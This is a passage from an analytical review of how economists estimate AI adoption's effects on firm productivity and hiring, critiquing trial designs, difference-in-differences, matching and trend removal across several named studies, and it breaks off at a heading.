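When a test randomizes products, the treatment can shift sales from control products to treated ones, a risk that randomizing customers mostly avoids. Suppose a better title leads a shopper to buy a treated lamp instead of a control lamp from the same retailer. Treated products gain one sale and control products lose one, so the test shows a difference of two even though the retailer's total sales are unchanged.

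A telemarketing trial described in *AI and jobs* shows another way a trial inside a firm can mislead. The company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without an AI chatbot. Less skilled agents took longer per customer with the chatbot's help, because it had already filtered out customers who weren't interested and left the agents with the difficult ones. Random assignment had balanced the customers, but the chatbot then changed which of them reached an agent. Only a measure that covers the whole process, such as sales per customer contacted, avoids this problem.

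However many shoppers take part, the retailer is one company. It chose to adopt AI and chose which seven uses to test, probably ones where it expected AI to work. The results are reliable for those uses at that retailer, but they can't show what AI would do at a competitor with worse data.

### The objection that trials enroll unusual firms

Firms that agree to take part in a trial are not typical. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) cites research finding that companies willing to run field experiments tend to be large and well resourced, which leaves out the smaller workplaces where most people work. Trials with whole firms have the opposite bias, towards young firms. In the Kenyan sample, 84% of the businesses were no more than two years old, and the startups in the INSEAD program had applied to a course about AI.

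A trial that includes only firms eager to use AI can give a correct result for those firms that is misleading about firms in general. If AI adds 5% to sales at eager firms and nothing at others, the trial will find a 5% effect. But if a fifth of all firms are eager, the average effect across all firms would be 1%.

A second limit is that the trials with whole firms sample almost entirely from the young ages at which McElheran and colleagues found gains from AI. A startup of a few people can reorganize quickly, so a large gain there does not contradict a loss at an old factory. The trials also differ in adoption cohort. The INSEAD startups used the tools of late 2025 and the Kenyan owners used those of 2023, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

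Careful recruitment can make the problem worse. Otis and colleagues recruited owners through Facebook advertisements and admitted only those who had completed three surveys over three months. As a result, 97% of participants answered every later survey, which kept attrition from distorting the comparison. But the participants were all patient enough to complete three surveys, and such owners may also be more willing to follow advice.

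Defenders of trials can reply that observational studies have the same weakness, and that it is harder to see in them. The instrumental-variable estimate in the factory study applies to only about 3% of the plants, and nobody can list which ones. In a trial the participants are known, so anyone can see how they differ from other firms. Organizers can also deliberately recruit older firms and run a separate lottery within each age group. If the effect were similar at firms aged 3 and 30, the objection would be much weaker.

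The length of a trial is a harder problem. The startup trial lasted about ten weeks and the Kenyan follow-up two months, whereas the recovery that McElheran and colleagues describe took years. A trial with older firms would have to last about as long as that recovery, and few companies would agree to go without AI for four years as a control group. A more realistic design is a staggered lottery, in which all firms get help with AI but chance decides which get it first and which wait a year. This gives a clean comparison for that year. After that, every firm has had help, so the trial can show only the lasting effect of having started earlier.

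Computer simulation is a cheaper alternative. The *Testbed* paper proposes simulating a company's employees and testing several ways of introducing AI to them at once, so that managers can narrow the options before running a real trial. Researchers who want random assignment because they distrust assumptions are unlikely to accept simulation as a replacement, since its results depend on how well the simulated employees imitate real ones.

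## Choosing the comparison group: difference-in-differences estimates of productivity

Randomized trials of whole firms are still rare, so most estimates of AI's effect on productivity compare firms that chose to adopt it with firms that did not. The four views disagree first about whether any such comparison can be fair. Difference-in-differences studies make the strong assumption that, without AI, productivity in both groups would have followed parallel trends. The usual estimator also introduces error when firms adopt in different years.

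### When early adopters serve as controls

The usual regression has two-way fixed effects:

outcome = firm effect + year effect + β × Adopted + error

Adopted equals 1 from the year a firm first uses AI and 0 before that. The firm effect absorbs everything constant about a firm, and the year effect absorbs whatever affects all firms in a given year. If every adopter starts in the same year, β is the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. If adopters start in different years, β is a weighted average of many comparisons, and in some of these the controls are firms that already use AI.

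Suppose two equally large groups of firms each have a productivity index that would stay at 100 without AI. AI adds 2 points in the year of adoption and 6 points the year after.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2022 | 100 | 102 | 106 |
| Adopted in 2023 | 100 | 100 | 102 |

Here β is the average of two comparisons. Between 2021 and 2022 the early adopters gain 2 points and the others gain none, which gives the correct effect of 2. Between 2022 and 2023 the late adopters gain 2 points. The regression uses the early adopters as the control group because they have AI in both years, but they gain 4 points because their effect is still growing. The second comparison therefore gives −2, and β is zero, even though AI raised productivity by 3.3 points on average across the years in which firms used it. If the effect had reached 8 points in the second year of use instead of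 6, β would have been −1.

Adding a third group of the same size that never adopts and stays at 100 raises β to 2, which is still too low. The error disappears only if the effect reaches its full size immediately and then stays constant, which is unlikely for AI if the J-curve is right.

### Ways to repair the comparison

The econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each adoption cohort in each year:

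effect on cohort g in year t = change at cohort g from year g − 1 to year t, minus the change over the same years at firms without AI

With the third group as controls, the estimated effect for firms that adopted in 2022 is 2 in 2022 and 6 in 2023, and for firms that adopted in 2023 it is 2. Their average, 3.3, is correct. Without the third group, nobody could estimate the 6, because every remaining firm has AI by 2023.

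A stacked design also keeps early adopters from serving as controls for later ones. Researchers build a dataset for each adoption cohort, containing that cohort and firms without AI, and align the datasets by years since adoption. They then pool the datasets but compare firms only within each one.

Both methods calculate correctly, but neither makes the firms without AI a good comparison for the adopters. Researchers use matching to find a better one. They estimate each firm's probability of adopting (the propensity score) from traits such as size, debt and past growth, then pair each adopter with a non-adopter that has nearly the same score. Matching can balance only traits that the data contain, and matching on past growth can mislead. If adopters grow by a steady 6% a year and other firms by 2%, a non-adopter that grew by 6% last year probably had an unusually good year. Its growth will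 then fall back towards 2%, making it look as if AI had kept the adopter growing at 6%.

The remaining repair is to subtract each firm's own earlier trend. This works poorly if the regression fits the trend to all years, including the years after adoption. If an adopter's productivity stays at 100 for three years and then rises to 102, 104 and 106 after adoption, while its controls stay at 100, the true average effect is 4 points. In a regression with a straight-line trend for each firm, the trend absorbs most of the rise and the estimated effect is 1 point. Fitting the trend only to the years before adoption avoids this error.

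### European firms and their American counterparts

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) sought a fair comparison using firms in the European Union and the United States. Their data came from a yearly European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms, for 2019–2024. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of its business.

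The researchers pooled the years and did not follow individual firms, so the study is cross-sectional and has no earlier trends to check. Among firms in the same country, sector, year, size group and age group, adopters had about 16% more revenue per employee than non-adopters. After the researchers adjusted for total assets, profits, debt and investment, the gap was 2.8%. About a third of the observations lack these figures and drop out, so the change of sample could explain part of the fall.

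Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with five American firms in the same sector and size class. The matched firms were also similar in investment per employee, innovation, issues of shares or bonds, and use of a formal system for monitoring performance. If most of the five used AI, the researchers labeled the European firm an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself. American firms' adoption should not depend on, for example, the talent of a manager in Portugal. The estimated productivity gap between firms labeled adopters and the others is 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 8%.

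Within a sector and size class, whether a European firm is matched with AI-using counterparts depends largely on its own investment, innovation, financing and monitoring. These traits probably raise productivity on their own, and the final regression does not adjust directly for innovation, share and bond issuance, or monitoring. For example, 71% of adopters use formal monitoring, compared with 46% of other firms. Some or all of the estimated 4% productivity gain could therefore come from good management rather than AI.

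The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret, because the regression uses the label in place of actual adoption. An ordinary instrumental-variable estimate would divide the productivity gap between labeled and unlabeled firms by the difference in their actual adoption rates. If that difference were 25 percentage points, a 4% gap would imply a 16% gain per adopter.

Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that the estimated gain rose from 2.8% to 4.1% because selection had hidden part of it. The 1.3-point difference is smaller than the standard error of the second estimate, so it may be chance. The study adjusts for firm age in four broad groups, but it has no adoption dates, so a firm in its first month of using AI counts the same as one in its fifth year. This matters because the estimated gain grows with firm size, from no clear effect below 50 employees to 4.0% at firms with 50 to 249 and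 7.9% at those with 250 or more. Larger firms may gain more from AI, or they may have been using it for longer.

### Small and short-lived gains in Ireland

In *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, which shares its title with the German study described earlier, Siedschlag and Duran (2025) followed Irish firms over 2013–2024. They combined matching with local projections, which use a separate regression for each length of time after adoption (one year, two years and so on) to compare the change in productivity at adopters with the change at other firms. On average the gains were small, appeared late and did not last.

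The data begin long before most Irish firms used AI, which leaves years of earlier growth to compare, but most adopters have few years of data after adoption. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reports that the share of enterprises using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, so only the early adopters have a long record. This makes it unclear whether a "short-lived" gain faded within firms or only seems to fade because the later averages include fewer cohorts. Suppose firms that adopted in 2020 gained nothing and firms that adopted in 2023 gained 3% permanently. The average one year after adoption includes both cohorts and is positive. The average four years after adoption includes only the 2020 cohort and is zero, so the gain seems to fade although no firm lost it.

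Siedschlag and Duran found larger, quicker and more lasting gains at firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security, and at firms with software that automates routine office steps. But firms choose how to use AI as well as whether to use it, and a company that buys AI for marketing may already be planning a sales push. A study that tests many uses will also find a few large effects by chance.

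Italian evidence is more favorable. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also uses difference-in-differences, on survey data linked to company accounts, and finds higher labor productivity and profitability after adoption. About 10% of the firms used AI in 2024, and these were larger and more knowledge-intensive and had higher labor costs. A firm with high labor costs has reason to reorganize in other ways when it adopts AI, which would also raise output per worker.

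### Large gains at companies with patents

In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) found much larger effects. They studied 2,600 listed US companies that had filed at least one patent in 2011–2021. They used a commercial database of software installations to find when each company first had an AI product at any of its sites, and 518 companies adopted during the period.

Acharya and colleagues used a stacked design, with companies that had not yet adopted as the controls. They followed each adoption cohort for up to five years before and after adoption. The 2,600 companies could provide at most 28,600 yearly observations, but the TFP regression has about 60,000 because the same company serves as a control for several cohorts. The margins of error account for this repetition.

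TFP at adopters rose by 8–9% relative to the controls over the next three years, with no clear change in employment or physical capital. The paper describes this as an 8.87% increase at adopters, but that figure is the gap between the two groups. TFP at the controls fell by about 0.7%, so adopters' own rise was closer to 8%.

An effect this large from a first installation is surprising. The products in the database include TensorFlow and Scikit-learn, free software that a single engineer can install, so a company may already have been expanding its technical staff when it first installed one. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that companies may adopt because they expect to innovate in the future.

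Their evidence on earlier trends covers only patents, because they plot eight patent measures by year relative to adoption but do not plot TFP. They also ran a placebo test that gave randomly chosen non-adopters fictitious adoption dates. The estimated effects should be near zero, but the fictitious adopters produced 19% fewer patents than the controls, and the effects on five of the eight patent measures differed from zero at the 10% level or better. One unlucky draw could explain this, and so could margins of error that are too narrow. The placebo result is still a serious warning, since it is larger in magnitude than the 14% gain in patents estimated for real adopters in the first year.

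The instrumental-variable estimates are not reassuring either. The instrument is how strongly a company's hiring in 2010 tied it to universities with strong AI research. Taken literally, the estimate for patents implies that AI multiplies a company's patents by about 450. The paper concludes that its results on innovation remain robust, but a figure that large suggests the instrument also captures something else about these companies, such as their access to talented researchers. Firm effects remove the influence of founding cohort on a company's level of productivity, but not a difference in growth between young and mature companies. The reweighting check balances assets, cash and market valuation but not age.

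### What matching changes in the earnings-call data

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, show how much estimates depend on the choice of controls. They searched about 340,000 earnings calls from 2010 to 2025, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors. They used a language model to classify whether each passage mentioning AI described actual use, and its labels matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. The data cover 13,331 companies in more than 90 countries, of which 9,021 never reported using AI.

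In a March 2026 draft, a company counted as an adopter from its first report of AI use. In a June presentation, it had to report AI use in two consecutive quarters. The table gives the estimated effects on yearly growth in percentage points. The first two rows use two-way fixed effects, and the June rows use an estimator that treats each adoption cohort separately.

| Version | Employment | Revenue | Revenue per employee |
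|---|---|---|---|
| March, all non-adopters as controls | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| March, matched controls | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| June, matched controls | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| June, quarters before ChatGPT | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| June, quarters since ChatGPT | −0.7 | +0.7 | +1.6 |

Matching changed the estimated employment effect from near zero to a clear slowdown. Switching to the new estimators changed the results less. In March, the Callaway–Sant'Anna method gave an employment estimate of −1.3, compared with −1.1 from two-way fixed effects. In June, the cohort-by-cohort method gave −1.0, compared with −1.4 from two-way fixed effects.

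Neither version shows a clear overall effect on revenue per employee. The estimates fit a J-curve, with a loss before ChatGPT's release and a gain after it, but the gain is significant only at the 10% level. Interest rates were also higher in the later period and technology shares slumped, and Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from those of AI.

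All the outcomes are growth rates, so the firm effect in the regression removes each company's usual growth rate as well as its usual size. This is a form of the own-trend correction, but it does not remove the normal slowing of growth as a company ages. The matching adjusts for sector, size, profit margins, debt and recent growth but not for firm age, so a young company could have an old one as its control. In the June version, only 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters have a match, so the estimates describe fewer than half of them, and the most unusual adopters are the hardest to match.

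A company may also report AI adoption to investors on a different date from when it adopted the technology. A company that plans to cut staff has reason to attribute the cuts to an AI strategy, and if it does, hiring would have slowed even without the technology. Rice and Guerrini mention unobserved restructuring plans among their caveats.

### Small online sellers

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has far more precise adoption dates. It studies a large Chinese e-commerce platform that added generative AI to the software sellers use to run their shops, and the platform's logs record when each seller used the system and for what. Tools for writing listings and editing images arrived in April 2024, and tools for running the business, such as daily reports and help with customer service, followed in July. Sellers got one month free and then paid 99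 yuan (about $14) a month.

Barwick and colleagues studied sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). They compared adopters with similar sellers on the same platform that did not adopt (Nordqvist, 2026, *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers*). Adopters' monthly sales rose by 51.6% relative to these controls, mostly because the number of orders rose by 47.0%. The average order therefore grew by only about 3%. An instrumental-variable estimate supported the result, and the smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains.

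Higher sales do not necessarily mean higher productivity, but adopters also spent less staff time per order, so output per hour of work probably rose too. A more serious problem is that when a seller starts to use AI may depend on its plans. A seller about to introduce a new range of products needs new pictures and descriptions, which the first tools produce. The new range would then raise both AI use and sales, and matching sellers on past sales would not account for the plan.

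The records begin in October 2023, six months before the first launch, which is too short a period to show a seller's seasonal pattern. A shop that sells summer clothes and adopts AI in April could appear to benefit from it even if its sales rose only because the season was starting. Matching sellers of similar products would reduce this problem. Shop age matters too, because a shop in its first year can grow by 50% in a few months without AI.

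Adopters and controls compete for the same shoppers, so some of the gain could be orders that adopters took from controls. Barwick and colleagues examined whole product categories to check for this. In categories where shoppers had found products harder to judge before the launch, existing sellers sold more, and more sellers and products appeared. They conclude that AI expanded these markets. This makes it unlikely that the gain is only a transfer between sellers, but it does not confirm the 51.6% estimate.

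*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* provides a rough comparison from randomized tests at an online retailer, where the largest effect of any single use was 16.3%. Almost three such gains would have to compound to reach the 51.6% estimated for the Chinese system. That is possible, since the system covers six business functions and small sellers may have started with poor listings. But the retailer had picked the uses it expected to work best, and several had much smaller effects, so some of the gap between the two results is probably selection bias.

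The five main studies use different outcomes as well as different controls, which accounts for part of the spread in their estimates.

| Study | Controls | Record before adoption | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Firms whose American counterparts mostly do not use AI | None | Revenue per employee +4.1% |
| Siedschlag and Duran | Matched Irish firms without AI | From 2013 | Small, late and short-lived productivity gains |
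| Acharya and colleagues | Companies that have not yet adopted | From 2011, with plots for patents only | TFP +8–9% |
| Rice and Guerrini | Matched listed companies that never adopt | From 2010, with mixed test results | No clear change in revenue per employee |
| Barwick and colleagues | Matched sellers on the same platform | From October 2023 | Sales +51.6% |

### Why passing a test of earlier trends is not proof

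The March draft by Rice and Guerrini failed the parallel trends test on the matched sample (p = 0.022). This test compares the two groups' growth before adoption. Rice and Guerrini attribute the failure to noise in a single quarter. The June version used the same data source and passed easily (p = 0.475), but they had changed the definition of adoption and the matching, and cut the number of pre-adoption quarters in the test from seven to five. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on such choices.

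A pass may also mean only that the test is too weak to find a difference. The five estimates for the quarters before adoption in the June version each have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. All five lie within one standard error of the pattern that would appear if adopters' employment growth had been slowing relative to the controls by 0.1 points every quarter, for reasons unrelated to AI. If that slowdown had continued, it would have averaged 0.7 points over the 13 quarters from adoption onward, which is most of the 1.0 that the study attributes to AI. The estimates fit no slowdown just as well, so they are not evidence that one occurred.

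Even a perfect test of earlier trends, with unlimited data, would cover only the past, but managers adopt AI with the future in mind. For example, two logistics companies might both have grown by 3% a year for a decade. One wins a contract that will raise its growth to 8% next year, and it buys an AI planning system to cope with the extra work. The system adds one point, so the company grows by 9% while the other still grows by 3%. The difference-in-differences estimate is 6 points, six times the true effect, although the earlier trends were identical. Matching on past growth would pick this same pair of companies. None of the estimators described above solves this problem, because the data do not include what the manager knew.

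Selection can also bias estimates downward. A company that expects its market to shrink may buy AI to save money, and its later decline then looks like a result of the purchase. Expected growth probably matters more for Barwick's sellers and Acharya's patenting companies, and expected decline for some of the companies in the earnings-call study. Selection alone could produce a positive estimate in the first two studies and a slowdown in the third, though this pattern is not evidence that it did.

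### Evidence that would settle it

The first improvement would be better adoption dates. The first mention in an earnings call or the first installation at one site is only a rough substitute for the date of adoption. Usage logs and payments to AI vendors give the month and show whether a firm kept using the product. With exact dates, researchers can check whether effects appear in the expected order. On the Chinese platform, for example, the listing tools came in April and the customer service tools in July. If AI caused the growth, the earliest adopters should first have posted more and better listings, and improved their customer service only from July. Sellers whose service had already improved in April were probably changing for other reasons.

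Even when adoption dates are exact, firms still choose when to start. A supplier can remove that choice by deciding when each firm gets access. The Chinese platform opened its tools to all sellers at once, which left the decision to adopt to them. If it had opened them first to sellers with odd account numbers, the release would have resembled a staggered lottery, because account numbers are unrelated to expected sales. Staged releases are common in software, but they do not solve the selection problem when suppliers begin with the customers they expect to benefit most, as they often do.

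The most informative evidence would come from running a randomized study and a matched comparison on the same firms. Suppose the platform gave a randomly chosen half of its sellers a second free month. The lottery would show how AI use affects sales among sellers who adopt because of the offer. Researchers could then ignore the lottery, compare adopters with matched non-adopters, and see how much the estimates differ. If the lottery estimate were a 15% increase in sales and the matched estimate 50%, matching would be unreliable for sellers who adopt because of the offer. Part of the difference could arise because these sellers gain less than those who adopt unprompted.

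Researchers could do some of this with existing data. In the control arm of the trial with 515 startups, some firms probably found many more uses for AI than others. Researchers could match heavy and light users within that arm and estimate the gain in revenue per additional use, as they would in an observational study. The trial's random assignment implies a gain of about 26% per use, if the workshops affected revenue only by adding uses. If the matched estimate were far from 26% even after adjusting for size, age and earlier revenue, the gap would show how much selection bias those adjustments leave, at least among young startups.

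## Do adopters hire more people or fewer?

Studies disagree about whether adopting AI raises or lowers a firm's employment, and by how much. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, June 2026), by two economists at the payments company Ramp and one at the data company Revelio Labs, reported that American firms that spent heavily on AI grew faster than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, September 2026), by three economists at Denmark's central bank, reported that Danish firms hired fewer people after adopting AI. Most executives see no effect on headcount.

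| | Kharazian and colleagues | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of adoption | Payments to AI vendors | Answer to an official survey |
| Headcount data | Online career profiles | Monthly payroll records |
| Comparison | Firms that adopt later | Firms without AI, after removing each firm's own trend |
| Result | +10.2% at intensive adopters, no change at others | −11% by late 2025, all of it at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff |

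### American spending records

Ramp's records show when each customer starts paying AI vendors and how much it pays. Kharazian and colleagues counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI vendors at least $100. Of their 21,559 firms, 5,633 qualified.

The researchers then divided each adopter's monthly AI spending over the first three months by its headcount just before adoption. The top third, the intensive adopters, spent an average of $34 a month per employee, while the rest, the light adopters, spent about $3. In the year before adoption, median growth was 8.9% at intensive adopters and 5.4% at light ones, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted.

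For this reason, Kharazian and colleagues preferred to compare adopters with firms in the same intensity group that adopted later, though they also published the comparison with firms that never adopted. The table gives the average difference in headcount over the first 24 months. It also counts warning flags, one for each month in the year before adoption when the two groups' headcounts were already diverging by a statistically significant amount.

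| Controls | Light adopters | Flagged months | Intensive adopters | Flagged months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt later | −0.6% | 0 of 11 | +10.2% | 3 of 11 |
| Firms that never adopt | +6.5% | 11 of 11 | +12.6% | 8 of 11 |

The result for light adopters depends on the comparison group. Compared with firms that never adopt, they seem to have increased employment by 6.5%, but the flags in all 11 earlier months show that they were already growing faster. Compared with later adopters, the gain disappears. The second row of the table alone would suggest job growth at both kinds of adopter.

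The estimate for intensive adopters falls by only about two points when the controls change. It still has three flagged months, and chance alone would flag about one month in 20. However, the flags are not independent. The researchers measured every month against the same base month, so an unusual base month could produce several flags. The flags are a reason to doubt the estimate, but they don't prove it is biased.

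The intensity groups are a further reason for doubt, because a firm's growth before adoption affects which group it falls into. Suppose two firms each had 20 employees in 2023 and start paying $400 a month for AI in 2025. By then, one has grown to 40 employees and spends $10 per employee, while the other still has 20 and spends $20. If the dividing line is $15, only the firm that did not grow counts as intensive and serves as a control for the intensive adopters of 2023. The controls for intensive adopters therefore tend to be firms that grew less, which makes intensive adopters look better. Firms that grew more tend to become controls for light adopters, which makes light adopters look worse. Using each firm's headcount on one fixed early date would remove this problem.

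The gain is also surprisingly large for the amount spent on AI. The gap between intensive adopters and their controls was close to zero in the month of adoption, about 21% after a year and 57% after two years, though few firms have data for that long. The 10.2% average gives more weight to the early months. Intensive adopters had about 27 employees on average, so a 10.2% gain means almost three more people, whose salaries would total roughly $340,000 a year. The firm's initial AI spending was about $11,000 a year. Because of this difference, Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, doubt that the spending caused the growth. AI could still have that effect if it helped a firm win many more customers, but a firm that was already expanding would show the same pattern.

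Intensive adopters are also small, employing about 44,000 people in total, compared with about 770,000 at light adopters. Applying the two estimates to these totals gives 4,500 extra jobs at intensive adopters and 4,600 fewer at light ones, which roughly cancel out. This calculation is rough because the estimates describe the average firm rather than the average worker, and the loss at light adopters may be due to chance. But it does not suggest that AI raised employment at adopters as a whole.

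The public account of the study was bolder. In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, a letter to Ramp's readers, Kharazian (2026) advised business owners who had tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it". Ramp handles its customers' payments for AI, and Revelio Labs sells the workforce data, so the authors' employers have a commercial interest in the result. In fairness, the authors themselves published the tables that provide the evidence against the bolder account.

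### Danish payroll records

Denmark's statistics office asks firms every year whether they use AI. It kept the question in 2022, when the EU's statistical office dropped it, so Bonin and colleagues could identify the firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They took each firm's monthly employment from a national register of wage payments.

Adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in occupations exposed to AI. Instead of comparing employment levels, the researchers estimated the path each firm was on in 2021–2022, extended it, and measured how far the firm later departed from it:

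gap = adopters' distance from their own trend − other firms' distance from theirs, within the same industry and month

If an adopter with 50 workers had been growing by 4% a year, it would have about 56 after three years on that trend. If it has 53, it has grown but is about 6% below trend. If similar firms without AI are 2% below their own trends, the adopter's shortfall is about 4 points larger than theirs.

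Employment at adopters was 6% below trend relative to other firms after two years, and 11% below by late 2025. The gap was about 15% at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The small firms recruited fewer people but did not lay off more. Across all adopters, the number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

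Bonin and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim causal effects. They think a firm's use of AI and its employment probably both follow from one overall strategy. As in the earnings-call study, a hiring freeze and AI use may be parts of the same plan. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, would not call the result a sign that AI is taking jobs in Denmark, according to Myllerup (2026) in *Nationalbanken*. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports her view that people who might have joined adopters had found work elsewhere.

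The researchers chose the 2023 cohort partly because, they argue, firms still without AI by 2025 are no longer a credible comparison for later adopters. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. It has since reached 59%, according to Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026).

This objection also applies to at least the first version of their own study, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, June 2026), which compared the 2023 adopters with the same holdouts, firms that never adopted. After two years, adopters were about 8% behind. Reweighting the other firms to match adopters in size, wages and hours worked widened the gap to about 14%. Differences in those traits therefore don't explain why adopters fell behind, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the non-adopters are weighted.

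### When a contract date decides

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used the timing of contract reviews to deal with firms' choice of when to adopt. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already used GitHub to manage their code. GitHub reviews each customer's contract on a regular schedule, and it had set these schedules before it began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023. Buying software at a large company takes lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, and a review already brings them together, so it is an easy time to add Copilot. One year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs.

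The review date is an instrumental variable for adoption. Among companies that adopted because of the review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, and hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Departures did not rise. Total technical headcount did not measurably change, because the drop in hiring amounted to less than 0.2% of a company's workforce per quarter.

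Review dates did not predict technical hiring before Copilot's launch or the hiring of accountants after it, which makes it less likely that reviews just coincide with budget cuts. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but this design leaves researchers less room for judgment than choosing among control groups would. The result is the best evidence so far that AI can reduce hiring at a firm that adopts it. But it covers one tool at companies averaging 8,000 employees, so it provides little evidence about a firm with 27.

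Raymond and Dillon also found that early adopters had hired more people each month before Copilot existed. They suggest that this earlier difference may explain why studies have found faster growth at adopters.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

**Country.** Denmark makes it easy to hire and fire and supports people who lose their jobs. According to the Israeli news report *מפטרת בלי בעיה* (ynet, 2026), a Danish central banker credits this system with softening AI's effect on employment. The system may explain why people whom adopters did not hire found other jobs, but not why adopters hired fewer people. The results also don't differ consistently between Europe and America. Aldasoro and colleagues found no adverse effect on employment at EU firms. A European Central Bank analysis that adjusted for firm size and age also found that AI was not yet replacing jobs, according to *AI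 not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Some of these null results may be imprecise. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with yearly company accounts, the plausible range ran from −8% to +5%.

A Danish firm counts as an adopter if it reports any use of AI, so many Danish adopters probably resemble Ramp's light adopters more than its intensive ones. The estimate for light adopters is −0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4% to +3%. This narrows the conflict considerably, though even the top of the interval is below the Danish 6%. Ramp's records also give the month each firm adopted AI, while the Danish study measures all 2023 adopters from January 2023, including any that started in the autumn. That would usually make the early Danish gap too small.

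Venture investors had backed 34% of Ramp's adopters but 9.5% of the firms that never adopted. Kharazian writes that a firm's source of funding predicts AI adoption better than its sector does. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the euro area, where venture-backed firms are among the most advanced users.

Funding can make a firm grow after it adopts AI even if AI has no effect. A startup that raises $5 million in March may buy coding tools in April and spend the next year recruiting. If its control is a startup that raises money in November, the difference in headcount reflects when each was funded. In the Ramp data, growth appeared 6–12 months after adoption. The Ramp study interprets this delay as time spent learning to use AI, but recruiting after a funding round would look much the same. The study's preferred estimate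 adjusts only for sector. By contrast, the Danish firms in the June sample were 22 years old on average, and few are likely to have been living on venture capital. The evidence fits the funding explanation well, but nobody has tested it.

Growth and decline both appear at firms of similar size, which makes the conflict worse. Ramp's intensive adopters, which grew, had an average of 27 employees, and the Danish losses came only from firms with fewer than 100. Small American firms do not always grow with AI either. Gupta and colleagues found that American startups with jobs more exposed to AI lost staff after ChatGPT's release.

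Among intensive adopters, the gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media, at 13.4%. It was close to zero in industry, trade and logistics, with an interval from about −9% to +8%, and slightly negative but very uncertain in finance. The Danish two-year gap of 6% lies within the intervals for both of these groups, so the two studies may not contradict each other outside the information sector. A separate Danish estimate for software firms would show whether they disagree within that sector.

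New employees may update their online profiles sooner than people who have left, which would make a firm that recruits heavily look larger in Revelio's data than it is. In a firm of 27 people, one outdated profile changes headcount by almost 4%. Raymond and Dillon also used Revelio's data and found a fall in hiring, so these data do not automatically produce growth. But the companies they studied are so large that errors in single profiles matter much less, so outdated profiles could still explain the growth measured at small firms. Ramp's rule of dropping firms from the sample when their spending falls too low may matter more.

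**Trend removal.** This could reverse the sign by itself. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone, and that firms grew as follows.

| | Yearly growth, 2021–2022 | Yearly growth, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | 8% | 5% |
| Adopted later | 8% | 5% |
| Never adopted | 2% | 2% |

Over the three years from 2023, firms that adopt in 2023 grow about 9 points more than firms that never adopt. Once each firm's earlier trend is removed, the 2023 adopters are about 9 points behind, because their growth slowed by 3 points a year and the never-adopters' growth did not slow. The difference between the 2023 adopters and later adopters is zero, which is correct.

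The years 2021 and 2022 are a doubtful basis for a trend because many firms were growing quickly after the pandemic, and hiring slowed afterwards even without AI. Raymond and Dillon found that the average monthly hiring rate among companies that never bought Copilot fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. The Danish study compares firms within the same industry, which controls for a slump that affects all of them equally but not for a sharper slowdown among the firms that had expanded most.

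The study's check of earlier trends cannot settle this. Adopters and other firms tracked their trends almost identically before 2023, but the researchers fitted each trend line to those same months, so neither group could drift steadily away from its line. After 2023, the Danish gap widens at a roughly constant rate, which either a wrongly extended line or a lasting fall in recruitment would produce.

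A general slowdown does not easily explain the occupational pattern, because it should affect accountants, drivers and programmers at a firm about equally. Employment in occupations exposed to AI fell 25% below trend, compared with only 7% in the others. Large adopters also moved staff out of exposed occupations while their total headcount stayed on trend. Some of the Danish decline is probably connected with AI, unless exposed occupations had grown unusually fast in 2021–2022, which is possible for programmers.

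The most likely sources of the conflict are trend removal and the kind of firm in each sample, especially venture-backed software companies. The definition of adoption probably explains some of it too. Country and size explain little. The Copilot study supports the Danish finding that recruitment falls in exposed jobs, but not the 11% figure for total employment.

### Analyses that would decide

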